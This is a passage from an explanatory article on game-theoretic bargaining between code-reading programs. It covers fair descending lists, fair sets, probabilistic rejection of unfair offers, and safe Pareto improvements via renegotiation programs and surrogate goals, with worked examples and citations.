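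Designers also have a selfish reason to reduce the deductions in their own lists. Suppose Row keeps the original list, but Column's program accepts any deal that gives Row no more than 95, without further deductions. The best deal that both accept is then (95, 97.5), which gives Column 2.5 points more than before. Row's designer can reason the same way. If both keep reducing their deductions, each player's payoff approaches what the other considers fair for them.

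### Armstrong's alternative

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposes going straight to that limit. Each player gets what the other thinks they deserve. Column thinks Row deserves 11 and Row thinks Column deserves 12, so the outcome is (11, 12), which gives each player one point more than (10, 11). In the example with 200 points, they get (95, 100) instead of (90, 95). Armstrong argues that this is the best they can do if neither may get more than the other considers fair.

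The disadvantage is that a player's own standard no longer affects that player's payoff. Column gets 12 whether Column's designer thinks Row deserves 11, 9 or nothing. A designer who claims too much loses nothing by it, and gains if the other program is a pushover. According to one comment in the discussion, if nearly everyone in a population starts with the same fair standard, a single pushover gives every designer a reason to adopt a more selfish standard. When two of these selfish designers' programs then meet, each grants the other very little, and they lose most of what they could have had.

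Another commenter objects that the rule doesn't deter spite in "pirates", players who care first about their own payoff but prefer the other player to get less when their own payoff is the same. Under Armstrong's rule, a pirate can claim that the other player deserves nothing without lowering its own payoff. Even a tiny deduction would make that claim reduce the pirate's payoff, so the pirate wouldn't make it.

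Players who would accept a loss to hurt someone else are harder to deter. In the example with 200 points, if Column changes its claim from (95, 105) to (90, 110), Column loses 5 points and Row loses 10. Column would think this worthwhile if it valued each point Row lost at more than half a point of its own. With gentler lists, valuing Row's loss at a tenth of a point per point would be enough.

Blackmail is also easy under Armstrong's rule, because one player can threaten to lower their estimate of what the other deserves unless the other raises theirs. One participant in the discussion points out that this problem is hard to avoid. Even if a random draw made one player dictator, players could promise to be kinder dictators in exchange for the same promise. Another participant thinks zero deductions are best between programs that can read each other's code and reliably refuse blackmail.

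That defence deals with threats, but not with designers who exaggerate in the hope of meeting a pushover. Small deductions seem better than none. In the example, deductions of a tenth leave each player only about half a point worse off than in Armstrong's outcome, and they deter pirates completely.

### Fair sets

Garrabrant's 2017 series *Cooperative Oracles*, based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure for any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which the player exploits someone else. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

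This fails if the fair sets have no outcome in common, so the series restricts which sets a player may have. An outcome r specifies how likely each player is to take each action. A response rule fᵢ takes an outcome r and returns the strategies player i would find acceptable there, and player i's fair set must consist of the outcomes in which player i's own strategy is among them. The rule must always return at least one strategy, any mixture of acceptable strategies must also be acceptable, and the acceptable strategies must not change abruptly as r changes.

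Whatever the others do, each player must therefore have some response that leaves them feeling unexploited. A player in the prisoner's dilemma cannot simply insist on half the gains from cooperation, because no response guarantees that share against someone who always defects.

The proof that the fair sets overlap has four steps:

1. Combine the players' response rules into a single rule, which takes an outcome and returns every outcome in which each player uses an acceptable strategy.
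2. This combined rule meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some outcome is among those the rule returns for it.
3. In such an outcome, every player is already using an acceptable strategy, so it belongs to every fair set.
4. Among all such outcomes, take those that are best for the first player, then those among them that are best for the second, and so on. No shared outcome can be better for one player and at least as good for all the others.

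The last step only proves that an efficient shared outcome exists. If there are several, the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

As an example, the series uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, their expected payoffs are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

Full cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, both fair sets contain the outcomes with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

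Now suppose each designer thinks their own player should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. The player who cooperates less would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the other would get 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Each designer wants the 1.1 for their own player. They also apply Yudkowsky's rule: for every point their own player falls short of 1.1, the other must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. Row's fair set therefore contains the outcomes that satisfy

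0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − U₁),

which is the same as p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. Column's condition is the mirror image.

By symmetry, both players get the same payoff u in the best shared outcome, and both conditions hold with equality:

0.8 − u = 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u = 0.69/0.9 = 23/30 ≈ 0.77.

Both players cooperate with probability 23/30 and get about 0.77 each, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, so only about 0.03 of the loss comes from the deductions, and the other 0.2 comes from the disagreement.

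Row's fair set in this example can leave Row worse off than if it always defected. If Column always defects, Row will accept cooperating up to 33% of the time, which gives Row −0.33 and Column 0.66. Column still gets less than 0.8, as the rule requires. Row's designer can prevent this loss by also excluding every outcome that gives Row less than 0, and the restricted set still meets the fixed-point condition.

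In another of the series' examples, Row again objects only to getting less than Column, while Column's program always cooperates and has no other requirement. Row may cooperate with any probability from 0 to 1. Every choice is efficient among the acceptable outcomes, because more cooperation helps Column and hurts Row. The fair sets prevent a clash, but the players still have to bargain over how likely Row is to cooperate.

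### Where the rule needs help

Yudkowsky's rule doesn't require the players' payoffs to be comparable. Row's program compares Column's payoff only with what Row's standard would give Column, so doubling all of Column's payoffs changes nothing as long as the standard and the list double too. Choosing the fair point may still require comparable payoffs, because the rule takes that point as an input. Each designer would have to choose a standard bargaining solution to supply it, and the rule limits the damage if they choose differently.

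In the battle of the sexes with payoffs (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, a utilitarian designer for Row and an egalitarian one for Column get nothing if each insists on their preferred concert. Armstrong's alternative gives them (2, 1), and Yudkowsky's slightly less. No outcome of the base game gives exactly (2, 1), so the programs need a shared random signal to reach these payoffs. For example, they can get (2, 1) by both choosing Bach a third of the time, both choosing Stravinsky a third of the time, and choosing different concerts otherwise.

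If the designers swap rules, Row's designer considers (2, 2) fair and Column's considers (4, 1) fair. Each designer now thinks the other's proposal gives their own player too much, so both programs can accept either concert. The rule doesn't determine which concert they choose, so they could still choose different ones.

Steep lists work badly when designers disagree strongly about what is fair. Suppose each designer thinks their own player deserves two thirds of the 200 points, and each step down a list takes 2 points from that player and 1 from the other. Row's list then runs from (133, 67) to (0, 0), and Column's from (67, 133) to (0, 0). The lists meet only at (0, 0), so both players get nothing. With deductions of a tenth, each would get about 59, and under Armstrong's rule about 67. Yudkowsky accepts such failures, and suggests that a list should perhaps stop well before it reaches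 the payoffs the players would get without a deal.

The other player must also be worse off after we count their other opportunities. Yudkowsky imagines a buyer who rejects the fair price for some paperclips and gets half as many at a lower price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms. The problem arises for a seller who deals with many buyers, but not for two designers who submit programs for a single game.

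With more than two players, it is unclear what the rule should be. One commenter asks whether a program should accept a deal in which some players do better than fair at the expense of others, and the post gives no answer. The procedure with fair sets applies to any number of players, but a later post in *Cooperative Oracles* describes how easily adding a player can make it fail. If the prisoner's dilemma gains a third player who has no actions and whose payoff is −U₁ − U₂, anything that raises the first two players' combined payoff lowers the third's, so every outcome is efficient. If each of the first two objects only to getting less than the other, the procedure may pick any outcome in which they cooperate equally often, including mutual defection. The later post then modifies the definition of efficiency to deal with such bystanders.

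Another commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal suggests adding a third player, Charlie. When Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other considers fair, and Charlie gets whatever is left over. Nothing goes to waste, and Alice and Bob still gain nothing by exaggerating. But Charlie would gain from their disagreements and might bribe one of them to exaggerate. The scheme also fails if everyone has to take part in the same deal, because nobody is left to play Charlie's role.

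### Rejecting unfair offers at random

Some games have no suitable deals between the fair one and no agreement. A program can create them by accepting an unfair deal only some of the time. An early version appears in the comments on the 2013 post. If Column insists on (11, 13), Row's program can accept with probability 80%. Column then expects

0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12,

which is exactly what Column would get from (12, 12). Row expects 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4, so both players do better than with (10, 11).

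At exactly 80%, Column has no reason to prefer the fair deal either. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) presents a version from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, which sets the probability slightly lower. Samin explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who considers 5 dollars fair uses these probabilities:

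| Offer to the responder | Probability of accepting | Responder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | Just under 5/6 (83%) | About $3.33 |
| $3 | Just under 5/7 (71%) | About $2.14 |
| $2 | Just under 5/8 (63%) | About $1.25 |
| $1 | Just under 5/9 (56%) | About $0.56 |

In every row after the first, the proposer's expected payoff is slightly less than 5 dollars, so an even split would have been better for the proposer. A responder who rejected all offers below 5 dollars would also deter unfair offers, but would get nothing from a proposer who made one anyway. One reader suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share it gives the responder. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder accepts an offer of 4 dollars only 40% of the time.

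More generally, suppose the fair deal would give the other player F, the unfair deal gives them G, and a failure to agree gives them D. The program should accept with a probability just below

(F − D) / (G − D).

In the version of chicken where mutual yielding gives each player 3, a program that treats mutual yielding as fair would yield to an insisting program slightly less than three quarters of the time, so the two would crash about one time in four. The insisting player then gets just under 3 on average. The other player gets about 0.75, compared with 1 if its program always yielded and 0 if it never did.

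The rule is vulnerable if the proposer can make another offer after a rejection. A commenter on Samin's post imagines a proposer who first offers 1 chip out of 12, then 2, and so on until the responder accepts. Samin points out that refusing every later offer that is less than fair wouldn't be enough to fix this. A proposer who offers 1 dollar out of 10 gets 9 about half the time, and can offer an even split after a rejection. On average, the proposer gets about 7 dollars and the responder about 3.

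Samin's remedy is to reject the first offer outright, explain the rule, and make clear that any later rejection will be final. The commenter replies that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought, and that a responder can't always distinguish such an improvement from a tactic. The problem doesn't arise in the basic program game, because each designer submits only one program.

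### Do such rules deter aggressive commitments?

Samin argues that the rule makes threats and commitment races unattractive to smart players. A player who commits to an unfair demand gets less on average than one who offers a fair deal. The program should apply the rule even to a "stone" that makes the same demand whatever anyone does, since otherwise players would gain by turning themselves into stones.

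One commenter objects that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will surely swerve every time, so players have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin replies that a program should always swerve for a boulder that nobody sent, but not for one that someone sent, or became, to make it swerve. To follow this rule, the program must know where a boulder came from. But a program that always insists on getting its way may look the same whether its designer hoped to exploit programs that give in or never considered how others would respond.

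DiGiovanni raises a more basic objection to the plan to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The plan works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other player chooses their policy in response to it. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to rely on either, because Column's designer may refuse to adapt to Row's policy for the same reason Row's designer refuses to adapt to Column's. An unfair demand can then be a sensible bet, even if it turns out to be a poor reply to Row's program.

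In the Nash demand game, an unfair demand can be a good bet even when few opponents are pushovers. Suppose Column's designer is considering a program that always demands 70 of the 100 dollars. Row's program treats 50 as fair and accepts 30 with probability 70%, just under the 5/7 that would leave Column indifferent between demanding 70 and demanding 50. Column then expects 49 dollars, 1 less than from a fair demand, and Row expects only 21. Against a pushover, Column would get 70, which is 20 more than from a fair demand. If everyone else uses Row's rule, demanding 70 has the higher expected payoff once more than 1 in 21 opponents, or about 5%, are pushovers.

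Row's designer could lower the probability of settling to 50%. Column would then gain by demanding 70 only if more than 43% of opponents were pushovers, but Row would expect only 15 dollars against an opponent who demanded 70 anyway. A designer therefore has to guess how many pushovers other designers expect before choosing how often to reject. But both versions of the rule are much better than never settling, which would leave both players with nothing whenever Column demands 70.

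DiGiovanni accepts that two players who both adopt Yudkowsky's descending lists avoid the worst outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. But one of them may not want to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy bargains with another called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly would normally back down, and doesn't mind conflict very much. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer lead to a damaging conflict, and may therefore demand more. Clippy expects to do better without the lists, so it opts out.

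Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would have demanded otherwise. The promise is hard to make credible, because Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done if it had expected Clippy to opt out. Readable source code solves only part of this problem. Column's program can check what Row's program demands from opponents that don't use lists, but it can't check whether Row's designer chose a higher demand in the first place because they expected lists to make disagreement less harmful.

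## Programs that renegotiate after a clash

If a program backs down when demands clash, it invites others to demand more, but it may get nothing if it stands firm. Designers can also keep the same demands and change what happens after a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries that would by default go to war over a territory. The countries could instead hold a lottery in which each one's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This would avoid the deaths and expense of war without changing either country's chance of getting the territory.

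Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to all players' strategies a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves none of them worse off, whatever the original strategies were. The last condition means nobody has to estimate how the players would have acted.

### The same demands with a cheaper failure

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, a desert with large oil reserves lies between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country's parliament leaves the decision about the desert to a commission that it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. A commission can demand the desert or not, and can raise an army or not. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions will raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

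The parliaments can avoid the war by giving their commissions new instructions:

1. The commission may not raise an army.
2. If both countries demand the desert, the commission must treat this as if it were as bad as the war would have been.
3. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones.

The commissions now face a choice with the same structure and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. When those demands would once have led to war, two unarmed leaders now claim the same desert, which harms neither country. The second instruction is needed because a commission that saw the clash as harmless might demand the desert more often.

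Let Π(G) be the outcome when the commissions play a game G. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if every player is certain to get at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G). To show this for the desert example, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other side does. They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if they differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs.

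The idea grew out of surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017. Suppose an extortionist would normally threaten to burn down a company's factory. The company appoints a negotiator who badly wants to keep a certain empty shed from burning, and who gives in to threats against the shed exactly as often as to threats against the factory. If the shed is slightly easier to burn, the extortionist will threaten it instead. The company pays as often as before, but when it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, it loses the empty shed rather than the factory.

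### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply safe Pareto improvements to program games, defining one as a rule that turns any pair of programs (p₁, p₂) into a new pair (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)). The new pair must never give either designer less than the old one, and for some pairs it must give at least one designer more.

Their first construction is the renegotiation program. It contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a renegotiation function, which takes any outcome of the base game and returns one that is at least as good for both players. When Row's renegotiation program reads Column's program, it does the following:

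1. It checks whether Column's program is a renegotiation program too. If not, it runs its default against Column's program and plays the result.
2. If so, it runs the two defaults against each other to find the default outcome.
3. It applies both programs' renegotiation functions to the default outcome.
4. If both functions return the same outcome, it plays Row's part of that outcome.
5. If they return different outcomes, it plays Row's part of the default outcome.

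Column's program makes the same calculations, so the two programs always agree on whether they have a deal.

In the Scheduling Game, the players' payoffs are (3, 1) if they meet at slot 1, (1, 3) at slot 2 and (1, 1) at slot 3. If one rigid program chooses slot 1 and the other chooses slot 2, the players don't meet and get nothing. Suppose the designers keep these programs as defaults and each add a function that replaces any mismatch with slot 3. Each program then computes that the defaults would choose different slots and that both functions return slot 3, so the players meet there and get 1 each.

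The first designer has given up nothing to get this. If the second designer's default had yielded, the default outcome would have been slot 1, the functions would have left it unchanged, and the first player would have received the full 3.

A change that never hurts anyone after the fact could still cost a designer bargaining power beforehand. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore go through the opponents a designer might face:

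- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the renegotiation program plays its default, as it would have done anyway.
- If the other program renegotiates but its function returns a different outcome, both programs play their defaults.
- If both functions return the same outcome, both players do at least as well as under the defaults.

So the designer never loses by adding a renegotiation function, as long as the other program doesn't treat a renegotiation program worse than it would treat the default alone. But this argument applies to every renegotiation function, so it gives the designer no reason to choose one over another.

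### Agreeing on the improvement

An obvious objection is that the renegotiation functions can clash too. If the first designer's function replaces a mismatch with slot 1 and the second designer's replaces it with slot 2, the programs play their defaults and the players get nothing. The designers are playing battle of the sexes again, but choosing renegotiation functions instead of time slots. Designers who want to be fair can fail in the same way, for instance if one chooses slot 3 and the other chooses a coin flip between slots 1 and 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem.

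DiGiovanni and colleagues first let each program accept a set of outcomes. Suppose the first program accepts slot 1 and every outcome, including lotteries, that is no better than slot 1 for either player. If the second program does the same with slot 2, both accept every outcome in which neither player gets more than 1. The best of these is (1, 1), so the players meet at slot 3. If the second program also accepts slot 1, they can meet at slot 1 instead. The first designer can therefore try for 3 and still get 1 if that fails.

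A fixed set can backfire, however. Suppose the first program accepts only a lottery with an even chance of slot 1 and of not meeting at all, which pays (1.5, 0.5) on average. Its designer considers adding (1, 1):

| The second program accepts | Result without (1, 1) in the first program's set | Result with (1, 1) added |
|---|---|---|
| **Only (1, 1)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Both (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5)** | 1.5, 0.5 | Possibly 1, 1 |

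Adding (1, 1) helps against the first kind of opponent and may hurt against the second. The designer would like to add it only where it helps, so the program has to choose its set after reading how the other program chooses. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the resulting program a conditional set-valued renegotiation program. Each one contains a default and a rule for choosing sets, and it works like this:

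1. It checks whether the other program is of the same kind. If not, it runs its default against that program and plays the result.
2. If so, it runs the two defaults against each other to find the default outcome.
3. It works out which outcomes each program accepts. Each program's rule takes the default outcome and the other program's rule as input, and returns a set of outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
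4. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks one outcome from the overlap, and the program plays its part of it.
5. If they don't overlap, it plays its part of the default outcome.

### Is choosing the selection function another bargaining problem?

The selection function always picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Both programs must use the same function, since otherwise each could play its part of a different outcome. If the overlap contains every lottery between slots 1 and 2, one function might choose slot 1 and another slot 2, so the designers appear to have a new subject to bargain over, namely which function to use.

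DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that agreeing on a selection function is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language. If the programs reach slot 1 under a function that favours the first player, they can also reach it under one that favours the second, provided both accept only slot 1. In general, programs that can reach an outcome under one selection function can reach it under another by narrowing their sets to that outcome. A designer who dislikes the function can therefore compensate by choosing a different set, and has no reason to fight over the function.

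Both programs have to narrow their sets to the same outcome, which neither designer can arrange alone. A designer who faces an unfavourable function can protect their own player by accepting fewer outcomes, but then the sets may not overlap. The designers will be indifferent between functions only if they expect the same results with the same probabilities under each. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but don't prove it.

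The formal argument also adds a stage to the game, in which one designer announces a selection function and the others say whether they accept it. The basic program game has no such stage, so designers have to guess the same function even if they don't care which one they use. A published standard would remove the guesswork, and designers should find it much easier to accept a standard selection function than a standard division of the payoffs.

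### The Pareto meet minimum

A designer still has to decide which outcomes to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that both designers will accept enough to guarantee each player the worst payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. The pair of these payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, it is

(m₁, m₂) = (lowest u₁ in E, lowest u₂ in E).

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Among these, the first player's worst outcome is slot 2 and the second player's is slot 1, and each player's worst outcome gives them a payoff of 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), the same payoffs as in slot 3.

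Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, calculate the Pareto meet minimum for two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that can divide a territory worth 100 in any way they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. Each country's worst efficient outcome is a payoff of 0, when the other takes the whole territory. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), compared with (−50, −50) if they fight.

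The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied games in which players can talk before they play. Rabin found that such players are guaranteed these payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not if they only have reasonable beliefs about them. Designers in a program game have only beliefs, so they need more than talk to guarantee these payoffs.

To secure the guarantee, each program adds particular outcomes to its set. Let (a₁, a₂) be the payoffs that the programs would otherwise reach. Row's program adds every outcome in which

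- Column gets exactly a₂, or m₂ if that is higher, and
- Row gets at least a₁, or at least m₁ if that is higher.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call these outcomes Row's Pareto meet projection. Column's projection is the mirror image.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose the programs would otherwise reach (0, 0). The first program adds to its set all outcomes that give the second player exactly 1 and the first player between 1 and 3. The second program adds to its own set all outcomes that give the first player exactly 1 and the second player between 1 and 3. Both sets now contain (1, 1), so each player is sure to get at least 1.

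If the programs would otherwise reach (1.5, 0.5), the first program adds only outcomes that give the second player 1 and the first player at least 1.5. It doesn't add (1, 1), which would give the first player half a point less.

### Why designers would accept this much

The paper's main theorem concerns programs that are each best given their designer's beliefs, but that leave some player with less than the Pareto meet minimum. If both designers extend their programs by adding the projections, each program is still best given the same beliefs, and both players now get at least the Pareto meet minimum. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

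- The programs can use shared lotteries, so that the outcomes in the projections exist.
- If we add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current selection, the selection function never makes anyone worse off. (A function that picks the highest total payoff has this property, provided it breaks ties in a fixed way.)
- Each designer is certain that programs which don't renegotiate treat a renegotiating program exactly as they would treat its default.
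- Each designer is certain that, if the other program reacts to the added projection at all, it does so only by accepting more outcomes from that projection.

Row's designer never loses by adding the projection if Column's program stays fixed. If Column's program accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some and the programs already had a deal, the new deal is at least as good for both players because of the assumption about the selection function. If it accepts some and the programs had no deal, the new deal comes from the projection, where both players get at least as much as before.

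The same reasoning applies to Column's designer. Once both designers add their projections, the sets overlap at an outcome that gives each player at least the Pareto meet minimum.

This shows only that adding the projection does no harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a designer who is indifferent between two sets chooses the larger one. Yudkowsky's descending lists can protect two designers if both use them, but here each designer has a reason to take part without knowing whether the other will.

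### Why the guarantee goes no further

A coin flip between slots 1 and 2 would give both players 2 on average, so guaranteeing only 1 seems too cautious. Suppose the first player's program currently accepts nothing that gives the second player more than 1, and a tenth of opposing programs never accept slot 1. The first player gets 1 against those programs. If the first player's program also accepted the coin flip from them, the first player would get 2 on average.

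But then a second designer could submit an opportunistic program, which accepts slot 1 from firm opponents but refuses it from any program that would accept the coin flip. The second designer then gets 2 instead of 1, and the first gets 2 instead of 3. By accepting the coin flip, the first designer gains a point against every stubborn program and loses a point against every opportunistic one. Accepting is worthwhile only if fewer than a tenth of the programs are opportunistic.

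Settling for (1, 1) doesn't create this temptation, because an opportunist who turns down slot 1 to get (1, 1) receives 1 either way. The Pareto meet minimum is the most a program can offer without making it profitable for someone to refuse the program's favourite outcome.

Two designers can therefore both have good reasons to stop there. If each is nearly sure that the other will concede everything, each will accept only outcomes that give the other player no more than 1. They end up at slot 3, although both would have preferred the coin flip.

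Further rounds of renegotiation may not help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate repeatedly and must improve both players' payoffs in every round. Suppose each designer expects the other program to concede a little more each round, until it offers nearly everything in the last one. Each designer then does best with a program that offers only tiny improvements and waits. Ten rounds that each add 0.01 to both payoffs would raise them only from 1 to 1.1. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, there are beliefs under which the players' payoffs exceed the Pareto meet minimum by no more than that margin.

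### How much the guarantee is worth

The value of the guarantee depends on how much worse a clash is than giving in completely:

| Game | Payoffs after a clash | Pareto meet minimum | One efficient compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Battle of the sexes with (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Battle of the sexes with (4, 1) and (2, 2) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1.5 |
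| Chicken with 3 each for mutual yielding | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| War over a territory worth 100 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Nash demand game over 100 dollars | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees each player only 0 dollars, which is no better than a clash. The Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each player because an efficient outcome can give all 100 dollars to the other. Two programs that each demand 70 dollars could therefore satisfy every assumption of the theorem and still leave both players with nothing. Ruling out divisions that give either player less than 5 dollars would raise the guarantee to only 5 dollars each.

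In the single prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee is less than each player can secure alone. The efficient outcomes include (5, 0) and (0, 5), so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0), but either player can get at least 2 by defecting.

Renegotiation therefore helps more with destructive conflict than with waste. It can stop two countries from destroying what they are fighting over, but it doesn't ensure that they divide it.

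### Whether anyone would punish renegotiation

The theorem depends on designers being certain that nobody will treat their program worse for renegotiating. The case for this seems simple. If Row's program acts exactly as its default would when it meets a program that doesn't renegotiate, the other program's designer has no obvious reason to treat Row's program differently from the default. And if Row adds only outcomes that give Column nothing extra for being difficult, Column has no obvious reason to be difficult.

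Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in the second part of this argument. In the Scheduling Game, suppose the second designer is deciding whether to accept slot 1, which would give the second player 1. Without the first program's projection, refusing might leave the players with nothing. The projection lets the second player fall back on (1, 1), so the second player loses nothing by refusing and may get more if the first program turns out to be more generous. This fallback was meant to be harmless, but it removes the second designer's reason to concede.

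A program could instead add its projection only if the other program doesn't bargain harder as a result, so bargaining harder would forfeit the safety net. *Update for readers*, a note on a July 2026 revision of the post by Macé and colleagues, outlines this repair as promising but uncertain. The revised post also calls the assumptions about beliefs "arguably strong", whereas the earlier version called them mild. Until someone works out the repair in full, the theorem is best read as conditional on an assumption that designers may have good reason to doubt.

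Designers who look only at broad categories could also punish programs that renegotiate. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni notes that designers who fear exploitation may avoid responding to the details of another program. They might still respond to whether it renegotiates at all, and a designer who refuses to renegotiate might demand more from programs that do. A safety net that depends on detailed good behaviour can't deter this designer, who never intended to use it.

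The theorem also assumes that the designers submit their programs independently. If one designer can publish a program first, their decision to include renegotiation could reveal private information to the other. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the core of the argument holds even when the choices aren't simultaneous, but this still needs checking.

Renegotiation programs depend on readable code more than most other programs do. Row's program must recognise Column's as a renegotiation program, which is easy only if both designers follow the same template. A renegotiation program in an unfamiliar format may fail the check, just as extra blank spaces defeat a copy-comparing program. Row's program must also be able to work out how Column's would have acted against a different program, to check whether Column's demands more from programs that renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests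 that surrogate goals might need less transparency, since the other side would only have to verify the change of goal.

### Whether a safety net raises demands

A safe Pareto improvement is safe compared with some original strategies. Oesterheld sees a gap in the theoretical justification, because showing that everyone does better than under the default doesn't show that everyone should choose the improvement over every other option. For example, Aliceland's parliament could order its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. The new instructions are better for Aliceland than letting the commission play the original game, but they may not be better than giving that order.

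Renegotiation programs partly close this gap because they can take any program as their default, whether it always demands everything or demands half. Given the assumptions about punishment, adding renegotiation to any program can only help. But the designer still has to choose the default, and may choose a more aggressive one because a clash now does less harm.

Consider a designer for the Scheduling Game who is choosing between a default that insists on its own favourite slot and one that yields, and who thinks the other default will insist with probability p. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 3(1 − p) and yielding is worth p, so yielding is better when p is above 3/4. Now suppose that any mismatch leads to (1, 1):

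- Insisting gets 3 if the other default yields and 1 if it insists, which is 3 − 2p on average.
- Yielding gets 1 whether the other default insists or yields.

Insisting is now at least as good for every p. If both designers reason this way, their defaults always clash and each player gets 1.

That is an improvement for players who used to clash most of the time, but not for all players. Suppose that without renegotiation two players met 90% of the time, splitting those meetings evenly between their favourite slots, and averaged 1.8 each. Renegotiation never hurts two players whose defaults stay the same, but these two would lose 0.8 each because it has changed their defaults.

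The other side may therefore refuse to renegotiate unless it knows that doing so won't increase the demands it faces. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions it could impose:

- Participation independence: a player demands the same as if the other player had not taken part in the renegotiation.
- Foreknowledge independence: a player demands the same as if they had known, before choosing their demands, that the other player would not take part.

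A player who demands 60% of a resource from everyone meets the first condition. The same player fails the second if they would have demanded only 50% had they known there would be no safety net. In the basic program game, renegotiation programs automatically meet the first condition, because the designers choose independently and the defaults don't depend on whether the other program renegotiates. These programs may not meet the second condition, and players can't tell from the source code whether they do.

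DiGiovanni finds the argument for the second condition less clear, but some of his colleagues consider it important. Oesterheld worries that someone who plans to hand over their affairs to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years might take more risks in the meantime because of that plan. One remedy is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. The agent making the demands then cares about the threatened goal and has something to lose if it asks for too much.

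### Promises that outsiders can check

Countries and companies rarely let anyone read the reasoning behind their decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for safe Pareto improvements that require only promises whose violation anyone can observe afterwards. A court could enforce such promises, or breaking them could damage the promise-breaker's reputation.

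The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which leaves them both with less flexibility. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. They still have to choose among low, medium and high demands, but each of them now gets exactly 1 more than before in each of the nine combinations. The demands have the same advantages and risks as before, so Alice and Bob should make the same demands as before.

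Another method is a token game. Two countries dispute part of a new seaway and can each claim it by announcement or by sending their navy. Instead of acting, each secretly writes down one of the two options, and they have agreed in advance what they will do for each pair of notes:

| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
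| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

They produce the new payoffs by using public lotteries to choose their actual actions. For instance, if both write "navy", a coin flip determines whether they both make peaceful announcements or go to war.

The token game keeps a 50% chance of war that the countries could have agreed to avoid, because if war were impossible, both might demand more by writing "navy" more often. Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so each country has the same reasons to write "announce" as it originally had to announce. A renegotiation program removes more of the danger but has to rely on the defaults staying the same.

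This protection still requires the countries to treat a rescaled game like the original. It also doesn't settle which token game they should use, and they may prefer different ones.

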